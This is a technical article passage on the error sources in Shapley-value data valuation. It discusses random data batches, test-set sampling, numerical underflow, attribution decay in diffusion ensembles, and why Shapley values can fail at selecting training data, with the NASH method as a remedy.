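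Storing answers mainly saves computation, since ten players require 1,024 stored answers instead of 10,240 fresh ones. An analyst with enough compute for all 10,240 could draw ten answers per coalition and store their averages, which satisfies the axioms and reduces the noise to 0.068σ.

The data can be random too. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, describe hospitals that supply a random batch of 500 patient records per request, because privacy rules and licences prevent them from sharing everything. Each set of batches defines a game with its own Shapley values, so the values change from one request to the next. Jia and Pei therefore estimate the average and variance of a hospital's value across requests.

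They also separate this variation from the error of permutation sampling. Suppose a hospital's exact value has a standard deviation of 2 points between batches, and its marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 5 points across orders of joining. With 100 random orders per game, permutation sampling adds a standard error of 0.5 points. The combined standard deviation is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06 points, and an exact calculation would reduce it only to 2. Averaging the exact values from 100 separate batches would reduce the standard error of the hospital's average value to 0.2 points.

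If fresh records are hard to obtain, Jia and Pei draw repeatedly from a stored pool. This makes the estimates more stable for a given number of requests, but adds error because the pool is a limited sample.

### Test questions and rounding

The test questions are also a sample. Because Shapley values are linear, a source's value is the average of its values for the individual questions. If these have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test set of 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 0.0063, or about 0.6 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 0.000001 would take 40 billion questions. An analyst who has kept each model's result for every question can estimate the standard error without training more models.

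Rounding usually causes the smallest error, but it can make a calculation fail. With 2,000 players, the Shapley weight of one middle-sized coalition is about 10⁻⁶⁰³, while the standard format for decimal numbers can't store anything much smaller than 10⁻³²⁴. Programs can avoid such weights by averaging within each coalition size or by using logarithms. Wang and Jia had to leave out Beta Shapley, a variant that gives coalition sizes unequal weights, on four of their 13 datasets because it was numerically unstable.

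### How small does an error need to be?

If a million training examples share a total value of 1, the average example is worth a millionth, so a useful error tolerance has to be far smaller than a millionth.

To guarantee a ranking, the error bound has to be small compared with the gaps between values. If every error is at most ε, the order of two players is certain only when their reported values differ by more than 2ε. Suppose a million values are evenly spread between zero and two millionths. Neighbours in the ranking then differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹², so guaranteeing the full order requires ε to be below about 10⁻¹².

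Choosing the best 10% is easier, because only examples with values within 2ε of the cut-off could be wrongly included or left out. With ε = 10⁻⁸, which is 1% of the average value, that is at most 2% of the examples. For ten data sources worth an average of three percentage points each, a 1% error is 0.03 points, which is less than the noise from a single set of training runs if σ is one point.

### When no single example matters

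For generative models, the credit due to any one part of the training data may be too small to measure. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied how much a generated image would change if one unit of the image generator's training data had been missing. Depending on the experiment, a unit was a single image, all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist.

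The researchers' largest dataset had 162,770 images, so retraining a generator without each unit in turn would have taken far too much computation. They instead built *diffusion ensembles*. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. An ensemble contains several such models, each trained on a different part of the data, and averages their predictions at every step. To remove a unit completely, they switched off every model that had trained on it.

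This works only if every other unit was used to train at least one of the remaining models. Dai and Gifford gave each unit a different code of zeros and ones that determined which models trained on it. Because all the codes have the same number of ones, switching off one unit's models always leaves at least one model trained on any other unit. The number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of models, and 20 models are enough for 184,756 units.

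The test went as follows:

1. Generate an image with the full ensemble.
2. Remove one unit and generate the image again from the same random noise and, if there was one, the same prompt.
3. Repeat this for every unit and record the largest change, which they call the *counterfactual radius*.

Across 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the training set grew. Dai and Gifford call this *attribution decay*. It appeared for single images, people and artists, and also when they divided every training set into 96 units so that each removal took away the same share. In one experiment with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever unit was removed.

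The ensembles differ from ordinary generators, so the researchers also trained 1,282 separate diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time. The radius again fell when the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 images. This supports the method, though only at a small scale.

Visual similarity was a poor guide to influence in large datasets. One ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a landscape that most closely matched a painting by Thomas Jones. When Dai and Gifford removed all of Jones's work, the ensemble produced almost the same landscape.

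Dai and Gifford use a leave-one-out test, which gives no credit to interchangeable data. If any one of 1,000 similar paintings is enough for a model to learn a style, the Shapley value still gives each a thousandth of the credit. They suspect that this kind of redundancy causes attribution decay. Shapley values can still divide a payment, but they don't identify a particular painting as responsible for an image. An approximation also has to estimate each small share accurately.

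The finding also doesn't rule out credit for larger groups. *GUDA* estimates how a generated image depends on a whole artistic style or object category, using a short round of additional training instead of retraining without that group. And even very large generators occasionally copy a training image almost exactly, which makes the source clear. Dai and Gifford cite a rate of about one in a million.

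### Do more accurate values select better data?

Many people compute Shapley values to choose a smaller training set, by keeping the examples with the highest values. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, showed that even exact values can fail at this. Their example has three players and two games:

| Coalition | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
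| 1 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

In both games, every player has a Shapley value of 1/3. In the first, all pairs are equally good. In the second, players 1 and 2 hold the same data, so a pair that includes player 3 is better than the pair of 1 and 2. Even exact Shapley values don't show this difference.

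Wang and colleagues prove that, without any assumptions about the game, no test based only on Shapley values can in the worst case compare two training sets more reliably than guessing. A game with n players has 2ⁿ coalition values, and the n Shapley values don't contain enough information to reconstruct them.

Shapley values are often more useful in real games. If replacing a bad example with a good one never makes any training set worse, the good examples get the highest Shapley values, and choosing them is optimal. Wang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression. On clean datasets, the examples with the highest values were only slightly better than a random selection, or worse. Shapley values worked much better after the researchers gave some examples wrong labels. With many wrong labels, the selected data matched or beat the best of 50,000 random selections. These experiments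 used sampled values, so estimation error may have contributed to the poor results on clean data, but the theorem applies to exact values.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, found a way to improve selection without computing the values more accurately. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for each training example and each validation question, instead of averaging over the questions. It then adds examples one at a time to make the following sum as small as possible:

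Σ exp(−λ × credit for question q), summed over all questions q,

where the credit for a question is the sum of the selected examples' Shapley values for it, and λ is a setting that the user chooses. Extra credit for a question that already has plenty barely changes the sum, so NASH looks for examples that help with the others. Choosing by average value has no such effect and can pick several copies of the same strong example.

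In the main experiments, NASH did better than ordinary Shapley selection at every selection size, including when the researchers fine-tuned the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B. It needs no extra training runs, because the usual calculation already produces a result for every question. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples using 5,000 validation questions took 53 seconds.

Tian and colleagues explain the improvement by assuming that each training example either only helps or only harms the answer to a given question, and they found few violations in their tests. Under this assumption, summing the Shapley values of a set of examples for one question gives a good indicator of whether the model will answer it correctly, whereas summing their values for average accuracy does not.
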